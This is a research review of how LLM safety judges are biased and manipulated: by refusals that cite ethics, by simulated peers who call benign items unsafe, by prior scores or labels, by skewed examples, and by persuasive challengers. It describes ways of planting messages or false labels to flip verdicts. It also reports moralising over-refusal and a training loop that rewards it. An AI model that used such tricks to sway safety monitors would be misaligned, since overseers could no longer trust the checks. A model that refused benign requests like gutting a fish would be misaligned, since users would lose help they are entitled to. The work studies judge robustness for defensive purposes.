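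GPT-4o's extra wins for ethical refusals came from calling fewer ties. Users called 41 percent of the comparisons involving an ethical refusal a tie, while GPT-4o called only 19 percent a tie. Ethical refusals lost about equally often with users and GPT-4o, so overall the difference in ties went entirely to wins. For technical refusals, the difference in ties was split about evenly between wins and losses.

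Length and topic do not explain the pattern. After adjusting for the length of the reply and its similarity to the prompt, Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. The corresponding estimates for technical refusals are 20, 20 and 29 points. Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both models penalised them less.

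Ethical disclaimers showed no comparable gap. Replies that raised a moral concern and then answered did about as well as ordinary answers with both users and models. This is reassuring about warnings in everyday answers, but the comparison is observational. Replies with disclaimers respond to different prompts and may differ in quality for other reasons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, by contrast, added their apology to otherwise identical text.

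Pasch calls the models' more favourable view of ethical refusals a "moderation bias" but takes no position on whether the users or the models are right. The users are not neutral, since each had just been refused. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, the chatbot's type of response accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's intent accounted for almost none. People who largely ignore whether a request was malicious can't provide the ground truth for whether the chatbot should have refused it.

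Votes may also exaggerate how much refusals matter to users. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measured behaviour instead, comparing what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after the same model answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough results, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation. The other six showed no clear effect.

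Pasch's figures don't show whether the judges' preference is a mistake, because they combine requests that deserve a refusal with requests that don't. A judge should prefer a refusal to a response that supplies ransomware, but it would be wrong to prefer one that cites cruelty to animals when someone asks how to gut a fish. The figures also compare ethical and technical refusals of different requests, so the judges may be responding to the request rather than to the moral language. A cleaner test would keep the request and the rest of the refusal fixed and change only the reason, from "because it could cause harm" to "because I lack the necessary data".

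If the preference is real, it could affect how chatbots are trained. Pasch warns of a feedback loop in which judges reward refusals that cite ethics, and models trained on those judgments produce more of them. Li and colleagues found a high share of moralising refusals in recent models, which is consistent with this, but companies may also have chosen the style deliberately. A judge that only labels replies safe or unsafe would probably not reveal such a preference, because it should label a refusal safe whatever the stated reason.

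## Other reviewers who call the content unsafe

A judge has to assess a warning or moral remark inside a response as part of that response. A label from another reviewer does not change the response, so the correct verdict stays the same and a changed verdict is easier to interpret. The most direct test of such labels is Hu and Qu's August 2026 study, the source of the earlier example about gutting a fish. It measures how much six simulated reviewers can sway a safety judge, and what happens when every judge on a panel reads their reviews before voting.

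### Six peers who agree

The judges were six open models: Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. They labelled 200 items from each of six datasets. The items include users' prompts, chatbot replies, conversations and descriptions of everyday actions, so "unsafe" can mean harmful, toxic or immoral depending on the dataset. XSTest, one of the datasets, pairs dangerous questions with harmless ones that look similar, such as how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process.

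Each trial had two rounds:

1. The judge reads an item and chooses option A (unsafe, flag it) or option B (safe, don't flag it).
2. The judge reads a message with a line from each of six peers, then answers the same question again.

In the main condition, all six peers give the wrong answer, in lines such as "Ava: My current choice is A." In the control condition, all six abstain. Three of the datasets also have a condition in which all six are right. The researchers wrote the peers' lines rather than using real votes from other judges. None of the peers has a title or gives a reason.

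When judging alone, all six judges called "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe. After seeing six peers call it unsafe, all six judges did too. On a harm scale from 0 to 10, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo raised their scores from 0 to 8, and the smaller Qwen model raised its score from 0 to 6. Llama called the question unsafe but still scored its harm at 0, so it may have copied the peers' answer without reassessing the question. This example is more extreme than most, because the larger Qwen model rarely followed the peers on other items.

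Across all six datasets, silent peers raised the average judge's false-alarm rate from 36.4 to 56.5 percent. Peers who gave the wrong label raised it another 31 points, to 87.5 percent.

The effect extended beyond borderline items. On three datasets, judges switched to "unsafe" on 85.7 percent of the benign items they had first called safe and scored 0 for harm, compared with 65.0 percent of those with a higher initial score. This doesn't mean that verdicts on clear cases are easier to change, since the judges that give the most zeros may also be the most likely to change their verdicts.

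### From one peer to six

Hu and Qu then varied how many of the six peers gave the wrong label. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the judges switched to "unsafe" on benign items they had first called safe.

| Wrong peers | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 44 | 100 | 100 |
| One | 29 | 78 | 94 | 100 |
| Two | 27 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
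| Three | 35 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Four | 52 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Five | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Six | 91 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first wrong peer added about 12 points on average across the four judges, but this understates the effect because two of them were already at the ceiling. For Qwen and Llama, the two judges below the ceiling, the first peer added 23 and 34 points. Two wrong peers out of six flipped Llama on nearly every item, although one or two flags from unknown reviewers are weak evidence by the Bayesian standard set out earlier. Qwen behaved more like a judge counting votes, with most of its rise coming after the third peer.

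Mistral's column is hard to trust. It shows a flip rate of 100 percent when no peer gives a label, but in another of the study's tests, Mistral's false-alarm rate on XSTest with silent peers works out to about 22 percent.

### Pushes toward "unsafe" and toward "safe"

The judges switched to the peers' verdict much more often when it was "unsafe" than when it was "safe". Hu and Qu compared each judge's verdict when the peers were silent with its verdict when six peers gave the opposite one. Judges switched from "safe" to "unsafe" 75.3 percent of the time and from "unsafe" to "safe" 16.8 percent of the time.

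| Judge | Adopted "unsafe" | Cases | Adopted "safe" | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0% | 423 | 18.4% | 1,377 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.4% | 663 | 1.6% | 1,126 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100.0% | 24 | 0.0% | 1,776 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.1% | 861 | 95.6% | 939 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.5% | 733 | 17.2% | 1,067 |
| OLMo 2 7B | – | 0 | 0.0% | 1,800 |

Gemma and OLMo account for 44 percent of the cases in which peers said "safe" and almost none of those in which peers said "unsafe". These two judges called nearly everything unsafe when the peers present were silent, and still did so when six peers correctly called a benign item safe. Excluding them raises the adoption rate for "safe" to 30 percent and narrows the gap between the rates for "unsafe" and "safe" from 58.5 points to about 45. The remaining gap comes from Llama and Mistral. The smaller Qwen model followed the peers in either direction,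 and the larger one mostly ignored them.

The two rates also come from different items, since for any one judge the first covers only items it calls safe and the second only items it calls unsafe. The second group includes plainly harmful requests, on which a judge is right to ignore six people who say "safe". Some of the gap may therefore reflect how clear-cut the items were.

The same difficulty arises in question answering. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions with six simulated peers. Models abandoned 15.6 percent of their correct answers when the peers were divided and 62.9 percent when all six were wrong. The share of wrong answers that models corrected showed a smaller increase, from 32.7 percent with divided peers to 51.5 percent when all six were correct. Qu, Fu and Hu point out that the questions a model gets wrong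 at first are probably harder, which limits how much the peers can help.

Their results are still useful here because the two studies share four models. Mistral gave up 61 percent of its correct answers when six peers were wrong, and Llama gave up 80 percent. Each figure lies between that model's rates for "unsafe" and "safe" in the safety study. If these two judges were simply easy to lead, they should have followed their peers whether they said "unsafe" or "safe", so the comparison suggests that the choice of label matters in itself. This evidence is only suggestive because the tasks differ in other ways.

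A fairer test would compare how much each message shifts the judge's log-odds of "unsafe" on the same items. On three datasets, every item appeared with each message, and Hu and Qu recorded the open models' probabilities for each option, so this comparison should not require new runs.

### How a majority vote makes it worse

The six judges also formed a panel, which flagged an item if at least four of them voted "unsafe". When peers gave the wrong label, the panel flagged every benign item in all six datasets, 1,483 trials in total. Panels of three had false-alarm rates of at least 99.6 percent.

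Suppose that all six judges have the same false-alarm rate p and make their errors independently. The panel's rate is then the chance that four, five or six of them flag a benign item:

panel false-alarm rate = 15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

The coefficients 15 and 6 are the numbers of ways to choose which four or which five judges flag the item. With silent peers, the average rate is p = 0.565, and the three terms are 0.289, 0.150 and 0.033, which total about 47 percent. With wrong labels, the average rate is p = 0.875, and the terms are 0.137, 0.385 and 0.449, which total about 97 percent.

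Hu and Qu used each judge's own rate instead of the average. The last column shows the panel rate this method predicts if errors are independent. All figures are false-alarm rates in percent.

| Condition | Average judge | Panel, observed | Panel, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4 | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| Silent peers | 56.5 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Wrong labels | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The predictions differ from 47 and 97 percent because the judges flag items at very different rates. With silent peers, Gemma and OLMo flag nearly everything, so a majority needs only two more votes from the other four judges. For the average to be 56.5 percent, those four must each flag about 35 percent of benign items, which gives about a 43 percent chance that at least two of them flag a given item. With wrong labels, the average would be 87.5 percent if five judges flagged everything and the larger Qwen model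 flagged about a quarter of the items, and those five would always form a majority.

With silent peers, the panel has a false-alarm rate of 47 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for its average member, largely because many of the votes are 3–3 ties, which all count as safe. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent judges is wrong more often than a single judge if each is wrong more than half the time, so voting should have increased the errors. Deciding ties by a coin toss would raise the panel's expected rate to about 62 percent.

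On harmful items, the wrong label "safe" raised the average judge's miss rate from 8.2 to 22.1 percent, but the panel's only from 6.3 to 7.7 percent. If six judges each missed 22.1 percent independently, the panel would miss about 12.6 percent. The actual rate is lower because many of the misses come from the smaller Qwen model, which follows nearly every push toward "safe" but has only one vote. Voting can correct an error that one judge makes often, but not one that most judges share.

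### A senior reviewer, newer models and attempts at repair

In another condition, a single "senior reviewer", a department head, replaces the six peers and declares the item safe. This reviewer never calls anything unsafe, so the condition does not show how judges would respond to an expert's harm label. The smaller Qwen model abandoned 99.4 percent of its correct "unsafe" verdicts and Llama 75.8 percent. Gemma and the larger Qwen model each abandoned about a third, while Mistral and OLMo abandoned none.

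Gemma's result with the senior reviewer is surprising because it never followed six peers who chose "safe." Its "unsafe" answers in the peer condition therefore did not reflect a general resistance to reassurance. Rank may explain the difference, but the senior reviewer also explicitly says that the item is safe and needs no flag, whereas the peers give only a letter.

Hu and Qu repeated the wrong-label test on four OpenAI models, with up to 40 benign items from each of three datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to "unsafe" on every item it had first called safe. GPT-4o mini switched on 78 to 95 percent, depending on the dataset, and GPT-4.1 mini on 8 to 20 percent. GPT-5.4 mini, a reasoning model from March 2026, switched on between 12 percent (moral judgments) and 58 percent (chatbot conversations), so the newest model was not the most resistant. When the peers were silent, all four models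 switched less than 10 percent of the time, which makes it easier to attribute their shifts to the label.

These are all small or old models, but larger ones can be swayed too. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, nine frontier judges kept only about 73 percent of their verdicts when told that three reviewers disagreed.

The researchers also tried to reverse the changed verdicts in a third round, using the smaller Qwen model because it had enough of them to measure. An instruction to think independently restored 44 percent of the verdicts, a reminder that the judge was accountable restored 28 percent, and a general call for vigilance restored 19 percent. The ranking varied between datasets and between directions, so it does not show which instruction works best. All three prompts came after the judge had changed its verdict. An instruction placed before the peers' message might work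 better, but the researchers did not test one.

Asking models to reason doesn't reliably help either. In their question-answering study, Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to follow six wrong peers but did not help when the peers were divided. Asking models to reflect on their final answer made them less likely to change it, even when the peers were right.

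### Does the effect count as a bias?

Verdicts on benign items clearly moved away from ground truth, which is the easiest to check of the four conditions for a bias. They also moved toward the label, at least for the judges whose verdicts could still shift in that direction.

The effect also has to exceed that of a neutral message. The comparison with six silent peers, who say only "no comment", rules out the possibility that judges changed their verdicts only because they were asked again or because peers were present. But "no comment" was far from neutral for some judges. Gemma's average harm score for benign items on three datasets rose from 0.6 when it judged alone to 7.6 with silent peers, perhaps because six reviewers declining to comment suggests that something is wrong. The silent peers left almost no room for the label to have a further effect on Gemma and OLMo, so it would be wrong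 to conclude that these judges are robust to it.

The control also differs from the wrong-label message in names and wording. Hu and Qu tested whether the wording mattered by rewriting the peers' lines as a plain paraphrase and as a vote tally. Across three judges and two datasets, every version raised the false-alarm rate to 100 percent, at least 44 points above the silent baseline, so wording is unlikely to explain the result. Hu and Qu did not match the messages for length.

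*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), by the same researchers, fills some of these gaps, though for question answering instead of safety. It removed the peers and kept only their answer, repeated six times as "The answer is B." The table shows how often six open models then abandoned a correct answer.

| Text added before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
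| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer from six named, hedging peers | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect comes from the repeated answer. Added length and the presence of speakers account for little of it. Naming an option that didn't exist flipped only 15.2 percent of answers, so the models were not just copying a letter. The way the text was introduced also mattered with two of the models, where calling the same six lines an unrelated random string cut the rate from 97 to 52 percent, which is still hard to defend.

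If this carries over to safety judging, an anonymous note reading "unsafe" could sway a judge about as much as six named reviewers do. But the two tasks may differ, because the main tests used the wrong answer that was most plausible to the model, while "unsafe" is not a plausible label for a cooking question. Plausibility seems to matter only a little, though, since a randomly chosen wrong answer still made the models abandon 60.7 percent of their correct answers.

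The remaining condition, that the label carries no information, is the most open to dispute. On the three datasets with both right and wrong peers, every item received both labels, so the labels were uninformative overall. But each judge saw only one message at a time and couldn't have known this, so reasonable deference could explain part of the shift. Deference can't explain Gemma's reaction to peers who expressed no opinion, and it doesn't easily explain Llama's verdict that a question with a harm score of 0 was unsafe.

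### Keeping the judges' contexts separate

Hu and Qu suggest giving each judge on a panel its own context, so that no message can reach all of them before they vote. Their first round shows how such a panel would have performed, since each judge voted before seeing any peers. The false-alarm rate was 21.6 percent in that round and 100 percent after the shared message.

That comparison exaggerates the danger in a panel whose judges see only one another's real votes. On the fish question, all six of those votes would have been "safe". Unanimous false flags would mostly occur on items that already mislead several judges. The risk is greater when every judge reads the same faulty summary, or a message planted to get harmless content removed.

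Real votes can still cause herding. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered difficult science questions and voted for the best answer. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1 percent of the time when the models could not see earlier votes and 67.8 percent when they could. With votes visible, some models cited the existing majority as a reason for their choice. They also saw the reasons behind earlier votes, so good arguments may explain some of the increase.

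Judges in separate contexts can't correct one another through discussion, but the benefit of discussion seems to be small. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five copies of a model with a simple vote among five copies. For Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 72 percent for a single copy, 74 percent for the best form of debate and 77 percent for voting alone. Much of voting's advantage came from arithmetic questions. On the one benchmark that involved judging replies, every method scored around 50 percent, so the study provides little evidence of how discussion affects a competent safety panel.

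Choi and colleagues also prove that debate does not change the expected belief in the correct answer, in a model where each participant counts its peers' answers as extra votes. The proof assumes that participants give every answer the same weight. Judges that accept "unsafe" more readily than "safe" would violate this assumption, and each round of debate would tend to move them toward "unsafe".

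Discussion may also make judges more susceptible to other cues. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge compared two answers and then debated a critic. In CALM's majority test, GPT-4o mini kept 74.6 percent of its verdicts on MT-Bench before the debate and 66.7 percent after one round with a copy of itself. Its verdicts also became less stable under the other three cues tested, so the debate may simply have made them noisier. Verdicts were more stable in a design where a further judge read several independent judgments and then wrote its own.

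A panel can also collect separate verdicts before allowing discussion. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) recommends rating an answer blind first, then reporting whether discussion changes the rating. In the study, six judges scored the same answers from 1 to 5 with and without seeing six people's views on the question. Mistral gave higher scores when those people were all correct and lower scores when they were all wrong, while Gemma, Llama, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite. Averaging the judges' scores could therefore hide the influence completely. The six people answered the question and did not rate the answer, so their wrong views may have made a decent answer look better by contrast.

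Putting judges in separate contexts keeps a shared message from influencing them, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Even in Hu and Qu's first round, the panel's false-alarm rate was 13 points higher than independence would predict, because the same benign items misled several judges. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier judges on safety data, also with separate votes. The judges averaged 71 percent accuracy individually, but their majority vote reached only 68 percent. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the panel's accuracy to 71.3 percent. The larger panel did better even though most of the added judges were less accurate, because the open models' errors overlapped less with those of the frontier models.

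## Earlier labels, scores and vote counts shown to the judge

Even a judge with its own context may see an earlier verdict in a record. A moderation queue might show how many users reported a post, and a revision log might show the last draft's score. These records may bias the new verdict toward the old one, even though nobody addresses the judge or argues for a verdict.

### Anchoring

Psychologists call this pull anchoring. People's estimates move toward a number they have just seen, even when it tells them nothing. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite the classic experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before participants estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates were 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. A common measure of the effect is:

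anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move as far as the anchor does. For the wheel, it is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie et al., 2025) tested 11 language models and found clear anchoring on 22 to 61 percent of questions, depending on the model. Some questions first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a suggested value. Others opened with an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. Suggested values anchored GPT-4o's answers on 37 percent of questions, and irrelevant numbers did so on 13 percent. An earlier verdict on the same text is more like a suggested value, so it may be harder for a judge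 to ignore than an irrelevant number.

### A low score from an earlier round

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested anchoring in judges with 20 texts of decent quality, five each for summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored every text from 0 to 5 in three conditions:

1. The judge sees the task, the answer and the scoring guide.
2. A note adds that the answer is a revision.
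3. The note also gives an attempt number and a random prior score between 0 and 3.99.

A score of 4 or more counted as acceptance, so every prior score implied that an earlier version had failed. Each judge scored each text 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
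|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell by more than chance would explain for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though the drop for Llama 3.3 70B was too small to matter. Claude's drop was the largest but varied greatly between texts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.14 to −0.25. The effect on decisions also depends on how many scores lie near the threshold. Gemma's acceptance rate fell further than DeepSeek-R1's, although Gemma's average score fell only about a quarter as much.

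If the judges were anchoring on the prior score, a 1 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 would. For one piece of creative writing, the value of the prior score made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 gave the text 5.0 with no note, 4.8 when the note called it a revision, and 4.36 on average when the note included a prior score. The probability that its score would begin with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7 percent to nearly 100, whatever the prior score. But for one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score.

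The judge may therefore be reacting both to the number and to being told that an earlier attempt failed. A harm label has no magnitude, so its effect is probably more comparable to the reaction to a failed attempt than to the reaction to a number. The experiment included no high prior scores, so it doesn't show whether an earlier pass would make judges more lenient.

### A wrong compliance label

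A second experiment used real data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had sorted 441 messages into three classes: compliant, drifting (presumably from the campaign's stated purpose) and prohibited. A classifier built on Llama 3 8B had misclassified 222 of them. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the same messages with and without an earlier label in the metadata.

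For the 222 errors, the earlier label was the classifier's wrong answer. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of them (21.6 percent) without seeing the label and 25 (11.3 percent) when the label was shown. A note saying only that the item was a revision did not have this effect. The cases were hard even without the label, since GPT-4.1 still made the same mistake as the classifier 66 percent of the time.

For the other 219 messages, the researchers randomly assigned one of the two wrong labels to each. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of them correctly without a label, and it changed 17 of those verdicts, or 10.2 percent, to the assigned wrong label. This figure leaves out any verdicts that changed from wrong to correct, but including them does not reduce the loss. Accuracy on all 219 messages fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent, a net loss of 17 correct verdicts.

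Some of the wrong labels were too harsh and others too lenient, so this is not a pure test of harm labels. Roughly 160 of the 219 labels in the group, or 73 percent, would have been too lenient. These include all 100 labels on prohibited messages, because both wrong options are milder than the correct one, and about half of the 119 labels on drifting messages. The group contained no compliant messages, so it can't show how often a false harm label makes a judge flag a benign text. The 222 errors may include some such cases, but the published results don't separate them.

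The experiment also does not show the overall effect of passing on the classifier's labels. About half of those labels were correct, and showing GPT-4.1 the correct ones might have improved its verdicts.

### Telling the judge to ignore the record

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two changes to GPT-4.1's instructions. In one, they told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. In the other, they told it to assess each criterion step by step before giving a verdict. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the result without an earlier score or label and the second is with one. All the scores come from one summary.

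| Instructions | Score for the summary | Classifier's errors corrected | Accuracy on the other 219 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 → 3.82 | 21.6% → 11.3% | 76.3% → 68.5% |
| Ignore the metadata | 4.50 → 4.04 | 29.7% → 22.5% | 74.4% → 74.4% |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 → 3.83 | 36.9% → 22.5% | 68.0% → 62.6% |

The instruction to ignore the metadata prevented the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages and reduced the loss of corrections, but the summary's score fell about as much as it did without the instruction. When the record was shown, the instruction raised the score from 3.82 to 4.04, but it raised the score by about as much when there was no record.

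Kapetanovic and colleagues don't explain why the instruction worked better for categories. It may weaken the influence of a particular earlier value but not the judge's reaction to a failed attempt. With the instruction, it no longer mattered whether the summary's prior score was 1 or 3.9, but having any prior score still lowered the new score by about 0.46 points. In the compliance task, the particular label caused the problem, so removing its influence fixed most of it. Alternatively, the earlier label may still have influenced the judge, but no longer enough to change its choice of category. Both explanations are guesses, because the evidence comes from one summary and one set of messages.

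Step-by-step reasoning raised the summary's score only when there was no record, which widened the gap from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Reasoning also helped GPT-4.1 correct more of the classifier's errors, but showing the wrong label still lowered the correction rate by 14 points. The earlier verdict probably still has an effect because the judge reads it before reasoning and can then look for evidence that supports it.

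*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) offers some support for this. It showed five judges two summaries from the same language model, but labelled one as a language model's work and the other as traditional machine learning's. The labels moved 29 to 51 percent of the probability toward the verdict they favoured. A prompt called SCoT, apparently a form of step-by-step reasoning, increased the shift in all five judges, to as much as 71 percent.

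Models trained to reason at length may be less prone to anchoring. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two reasoning models had the lowest rates of anchoring, 22 and 25 percent, but they were also among the most capable models. Yao and colleagues avoided this confound by testing the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its thinking mode on and off. Changing the recorded decisions on similar past cases from "DENY" to "APPROVE" raised its approval rate by 55 points with thinking off and by 38 with it on. Thinking also made the model much stricter when it saw no past cases, which may explain some of the difference.

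### Invented vote shares

Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with explicit harm labels in *Hate Personified*. They asked two models, FlanT5-XXL and GPT-3.5, whether posts were hateful. They put an invented vote before each post, such as "The following statement was labeled hateful by 75% annotators". Some versions gave the share who had voted "non-hateful" instead. The posts came from HateXplain, a dataset of about 11,000 English posts. Human annotators had labelled 43 percent of these hateful.

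When shown no vote, FlanT5-XXL labeled 56 percent of the posts hateful. The table shows how adding a vote changed this figure, averaged over many temperature settings. Each row describes one vote in two ways.

| Share voting "hateful" | Posts called hateful, line gives the "hateful" share | Posts called hateful, line gives the "non-hateful" share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 11% |
| 25% | 67% | 44% |
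| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 75% | 79% | 56% |
| 100% | 81% | 77% |

When the line showed a 100 percent vote for "hateful", the model flagged far more posts than were hateful, so it must have flagged at least two-thirds of the benign ones. When the line showed a 100 percent vote for "non-hateful", the model must have missed at least three-quarters of the hateful posts.

The wording of the vote line mattered as well as the number in it. A reported even split raised the share of posts the model called hateful to 72 percent when the line used the word "hateful", but left it at 57 percent when the line said "non-hateful". A line saying that 25 percent of annotators had voted "hateful" also made the model flag more posts than it did with no vote, although that means most annotators disagreed. The word itself therefore seems to push the model toward "hateful", separately from the vote count.

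GPT-3.5 also responded to the size of the vote, unlike the judges in CALM's majority test. Its labels agreed more closely when the stated percentages were similar.

Masud and colleagues also used a second dataset, in which 45 percent of posts were hateful, to test labels attributed to one person described by a trait such as gender, religion or education. GPT-3.5 classified 60 to 77 percent of posts as hateful when the attributed label was "hateful", and 35 to 60 percent when it was "non-hateful". For FlanT5-XXL, the figures were 39 to 61 percent and at most 3 percent. Non-hateful labels affected FlanT5-XXL more than hateful labels did, the opposite of Hu and Qu's overall result.

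It is harder to say whether following the votes was a mistake. HateXplain's ground truth is itself a majority vote of annotators, so a genuine report that every annotator had called a post hateful would determine the correct label. The votes were invented, but the models had no way to detect this. Masud and colleagues point out that real user reports could similarly help a moderation system, while false reports could mislead it. They advise against putting such numbers in the prompt unless someone has checked their quality.

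### Verdicts on other items

A judge may also see earlier verdicts on different items. Developers often put a few worked examples in the instructions to show the judge what standard to apply. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) adds a scored example from the same category to make the judge's scoring more consistent. But the mix of verdicts in such examples can bias the judge.

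Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave Llama 3.1 8B four examples and had it decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference answer. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the set of examples. On two datasets of 200 answers each, they compared the judge's acceptance rate with that of human annotators:

| Verdicts in the examples | First dataset: judge minus humans (points) | Second dataset: judge minus humans (points) |
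|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Two accepted, two rejected (two sets) | −1.0 and −1.5 | −2.0 and +2.5 |
| Three accepted, one rejected | +29.5 | +19.5 |

Examples skewed toward acceptance made the judge approve more answers, but examples skewed toward rejection did not make it approve fewer. On the first dataset, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only 7 when shown the acceptance-heavy set. If the same happened in safety judging, mostly "safe" examples would make a judge miss harm, while mostly "unsafe" ones would have little effect.

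The evidence for this asymmetry is thin, though. Ahmad and colleagues tested each skew with only one set of examples, and no skew was more extreme than three to one. The acceptance-heavy set also contained a different mix of question types. They suggest that the judge already leaned toward acceptance, so the rejection examples only offset that tendency. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three of four cases.

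Yao and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry in refund and claim decisions. They showed DeepSeek past cases that were near-copies of the new request and came from the same policy, so these cases carried more information about the right decision than Ahmad and colleagues' examples did. Compared with the same cases without recorded decisions, "APPROVE" labels raised the approval rate by about 13 points and "DENY" labels lowered it by 29. When the past cases instead resembled a different request, the effect of switching between the two labels fell from 43 points to 9.

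The facts of the past cases had the reverse effect. When no decisions were recorded, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside stronger cases. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) reports a similar effect in search, where a model scored identical documents differently depending on how relevant the preceding ones were. A series of extreme posts in a moderation log could therefore make a borderline post look mild, while their "unsafe" labels could push the judge to flag it.

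A judge's own previous verdicts can also influence it if it handles many items in one conversation. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers before each new item. The history changed the models' usual answer in 15.3 percent of cases overall and in about 11 percent of content moderation cases. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as 50.

The direction of this effect is uncertain. Temkit concludes that earlier "no" answers have more influence than earlier "yes" answers, and that even a balanced history pushes models toward "no". But under the paper's formula, the reported scores mean that "no" became less common. In a separate test of two models on code review, histories of both kinds raised the probability of "yes".

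Temkit's simplest remedy is to start a new conversation for each item. That doesn't help when the judge needs past cases to apply a policy consistently, so Yao and colleagues tested ways to limit the effect of wrong labels. They reversed a quarter of the stored decisions. This shifted DeepSeek's decisions toward the errors by 18 points when the errors were random and by 40 when they affected the most similar cases. Hiding the recorded decisions cut these shifts to 3 and 17 points. Having a model decide each past case again before the judge saw it cut the 40-point shift to between 5 and 10, but the checking model introduced new mistakes. The checks removed only 31 to 50 percent of the shift from random errors on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which also counts those new mistakes.

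## Critics and opponents who argue that a response is harmful

Unlike an old score in a log, a critic can give reasons, answer the judge's objections and keep repeating the charge. This could happen in an automated moderation appeal, where someone affected by the judge's verdict, or a model acting for that person, argues for the opposite one.

### Ten rounds of disagreement

*Jagged Judges*, the Meta study of nine frontier models, measured how often such a challenge changes a verdict. It used six datasets: three on the safety of chatbot conversations (WildGuard, AEGIS and HH-RLHF), one on toxic language (ToxiGen), one on AI-written text and one on replies to political requests. The judges gave two-way verdicts, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and in separate runs gave scores from 1 to 5. Counting both formats and the two scoring guides used for the political replies, there were 14 tasks.

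Each judge first gave a verdict without any pressure. A challenger then disputed it in up to ten messages, using one of six approaches:

1. **Doubt:** the challenger asks whether the judge is sure and tells it to reconsider.
2. **Counterargument:** the challenger states the opposite verdict and argues for it.
3. **Expert:** the challenger attributes the opposite verdict and the argument to a specialist with 15 years' experience.
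4. **Consensus:** the challenger reports that three independent reviewers all disagree with the judge, and gives an argument from each.
5. **Mixture:** the challenger uses the four messages above in random order.
6. **Persuader:** another model reads the conversation and tailors each message to the judge's last reply.

The experts and reviewers were fictional, and other models had written their arguments in advance. The table averages the results for the three safety datasets and ToxiGen after ten turns. A score counts as changed only if it moved at least two places, or from the middle of the scale to one end.

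| Challenge | Two-way verdicts changed | Scores changed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 25% | 12% |
| Counterargument | 17% | 5% |
| Expert | 19% | 6% |
| Consensus | 32% | 37% |
| Mixture | 27% | 20% |
| Persuader | 73% | 73% |

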